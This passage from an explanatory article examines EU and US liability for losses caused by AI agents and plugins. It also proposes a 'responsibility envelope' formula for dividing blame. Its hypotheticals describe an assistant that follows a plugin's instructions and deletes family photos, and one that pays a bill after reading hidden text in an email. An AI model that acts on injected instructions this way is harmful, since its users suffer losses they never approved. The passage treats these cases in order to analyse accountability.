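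Suppose instead that Ana buys a newer version of the assistant for use at home, along with a plugin for organising files. The plugin's instructions describe old photographs as clutter, and the assistant deletes her family pictures. This is the kind of loss the directive covers. Her claim would go roughly as follows:

1. **Defect.** She has to show that the product lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. The court would consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. An agent maker that invites people to install plugins can hardly call their effects unforeseeable.
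2. **Agent maker.** The maker answers for its own product. It also answers for a defective component whose integration it carried out, authorised or consented to.
3. **Plugin vendor.** The vendor answers for the defective component too, but it has a defence if it can prove that the defect in the assistant came from the assistant's design.
4. **Payment.** If both are liable, Ana can recover the whole amount from either of them. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law.

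The second step will probably cause disputes. A maker that lists a plugin in its own official marketplace appears to have consented to the plugin's integration. It is less clear whether a maker consents when its software merely lets users add plugins from anywhere. If the maker has not consented, the plugin vendor may still be liable as the manufacturer of a separate product.

A third party's misconduct doesn't reduce what a liable company owes the injured person, so the agent maker couldn't pay less because a stranger exploited the defect. The injured person's own fault can reduce the amount. A company might therefore argue that Ana was at fault because she clicked yes to the deletion, and the court would have to decide whether the prompt gave her a fair chance to understand what she was approving. No contract or licence term can exclude the company's liability to her under the directive.

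The directive also helps people who can't reconstruct what an agent did. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that never kept a log has no log to disclose, but where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

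The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's free skill in a public registry would probably be exempt, but a company that builds the skill into a commercial product is still responsible for that product.

Ana's firm can rely only on its contracts and national negligence law, which the directive does not replace. A clause that excludes liability is much more likely to matter in such a claim. The business with the 4,800-euro loss therefore has weaker protection than the home user with the missing photographs.

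### Logs and the people who watch the agent

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide or use AI systems, but its main duties on logging and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in recruitment, but probably not an assistant that pays invoices.

The logging rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article lists specific fields, including the people who verified a result, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't expressly require a log to name the subagent, plugin or document behind an action, so a log with the attribution gap might satisfy it.

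Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the system's instructions, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That requirement is a sensible answer to the moral crumple zone, because an employer couldn't meet it by putting an untrained bookkeeper in front of hundreds of prompts.

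Under the product liability directive, a person has three years to sue after they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. An organisation that deletes its logs after six months, the earliest permitted date, may no longer have the evidence when a claim arrives.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

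Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation also takes on the provider's duties if it changes an ordinary system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If Ana's employer started using the assistant to rank job applicants, it could become legally responsible for much of what the agent maker would otherwise have to do. The agent maker would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not for high-risk use.

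### Agents, tools and products in US law

In everyday legal language, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under their control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Ana can be her employer's agent in this sense, but the payments subagent can't. If a firm is responsible for what its assistant does, it is responsible as the assistant's user, much as it would be for a machine.

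A federal appeals court reached a similar result in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney granted an order against Perplexity in March because the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. Stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect.

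Perplexity's Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to the company's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court nevertheless considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports.

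The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two computer-access laws. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the judges worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and that they said they were not creating a new legal regime for agentic AI. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position, quotes them as saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

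This reasoning suggests that in Ana's case the firm, not the agent maker, used the bank's system. That doesn't settle who should bear the loss, because someone who uses a tool can still have a claim against whoever made it badly.

A negligence claim in the US requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage caused by the breach. Product liability law varies by state, and courts haven't agreed on when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas its chatbot expressed. But that case involved a death. When a faulty product causes its buyer only financial loss, US courts generally limit the buyer to claims under the contract, which may well exclude the loss.

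The law doesn't currently treat a model or a plugin as an agent that can bear blame, so only the people and companies that make, operate or use them can be liable. Under the new EU directive, both are software that can count as products or components. In the United States they are tools, and in some cases perhaps products.

### Agreeing on obligations in advance

People usually turn to contracts, policies and statutes to divide blame after a loss. Hu and colleagues propose a "responsibility envelope" that the parties would write before anyone uses the system. It would state each party's duties, when that party must intervene, and how much weight different kinds of responsibility will carry.

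An envelope for Ana's assistant might have looked like this:

| Party | Obligation | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Check every payee against a supplier list | Not done |
| Agent maker | Limit each approval to the payee in the prompt | Not done |
| Mail plugin vendor | Mark text that a reader couldn't see | Not done |
| Invoice plugin vendor | Flag any account number it hasn't seen before | Not done |
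| Ana | Read the prompts she receives | Done |

Hu and colleagues then assign each party a number for its share of responsibility. The calculation starts with how much the party's conduct raised the probability of the harm:

contribution = P(harm) − P(harm without this party's relevant decisions)

A party's share is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't. All the shares, together with a remainder for institutions such as regulators and standards bodies, must add up to 1. (The degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern define have no such requirement.)

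Suppose tests show that the hidden text leads to the payment in one run out of five, and never does if any one of the five parties above acts differently. Each party's contribution is then 0.2. Ana couldn't have foreseen the payment, so her share is zero. If the other four could have foreseen it and institutions bear nothing, each one's share is 1/4, or 1,200 euros.

A full assessment would have more detail. Hu and colleagues arrange responsibility in a tensor, here a three-dimensional table with an entry for each party, harm and kind of responsibility. The kinds include law, ethics, professional conduct and technical standards. A party's total share is the weighted sum of its entries for one harm:

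share = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Each R is the party's responsibility of one kind, and the weights w add up to 1. The mail vendor might have a high R for technical standards and a low one for professional conduct. Its total would then depend on how much weight the parties had agreed to give each.

The formula doesn't determine how much of the blame goes to institutions. The four parties could each have a share of 0.1, leaving 0.6 for institutions, or a share of 1/4, leaving nothing. Both divisions meet all the stated conditions, but the mail vendor would owe 480 euros under the first and 1,200 under the second, so someone has to choose between them.

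It also fails when either of two plugins would have been enough. If Ana's reminders plugin and invoice plugin both report the false bill, removing one of them leaves the probability unchanged. Each plugin's contribution is therefore zero and neither vendor is responsible, although either vendor would have been if only its plugin had reported the bill. The stranger is missing from the table, which lists only those who build, deploy, maintain or use the system. This may be convenient for dividing compensation, but it is a strange way to assign blame.

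### An incident from a benchmark

Hu and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an agent that does website tasks in the WebArena benchmark. A monitor compares the agent's recent steps with patterns from earlier runs and estimates the risk of failure. One warning pattern, a search query that doesn't fit the task, has a risk of 0.510 and typically appears a quarter of the way through a run. Another, leaving for an external search engine, has a risk of 0.434 and typically appears about 40% of the way through.

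They blame the skill's developer for the bad query, for not specifying where the agent should search, and the platform's operator for the detour, for not restricting navigation. The agent's developer bears some responsibility for not testing the components together, the user bears almost none, and institutions bear the rest. They don't give numerical shares because no one had set the weights.

The example shows that a monitor can give early warning. If Ana's assistant had paused at the first sign of an unusual payment, there might have been no loss to divide. But the monitor only estimates how likely a run is to fail, not how likely it would have been to fail with a better skill, which is the other half of the formula. The researchers used their own judgement to get from "this query looks wrong" to "the skill's developer is responsible", and a developer could reasonably answer that the model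 wrote the query.

Hu and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that detailed records cost money and favour large companies. They answer that the real obstacle to using agents is a lack of trust, which good records would reduce. That may be true of a hospital or a bank, but it does little to help someone who writes a free plugin and would have to produce the records. The second objection is that people with different values will never agree on the weights. They answer that the disagreement exists anyway, and that explicit weights at least make it visible. This is partly persuasive, though a large agent maker could visibly impose weights that suit itself, just as it can now impose its terms of service.

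Their legal argument is partly out of date because it discusses a presumption of fault in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025. The product liability directive also has presumptions, but they concern defects and causation, and the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

The AI Act contains the closest existing requirement to an envelope. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its tools or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The July 2026 regulation added fines for breaking this rule. The rule covers cooperation between the companies, not the division of a loss, and it exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools. *Recital 89* only encourages these suppliers to document their work. An envelope could therefore bind the vendors Ana's firm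 pays, but the author of a free skill from a public registry might never have heard of the firm.
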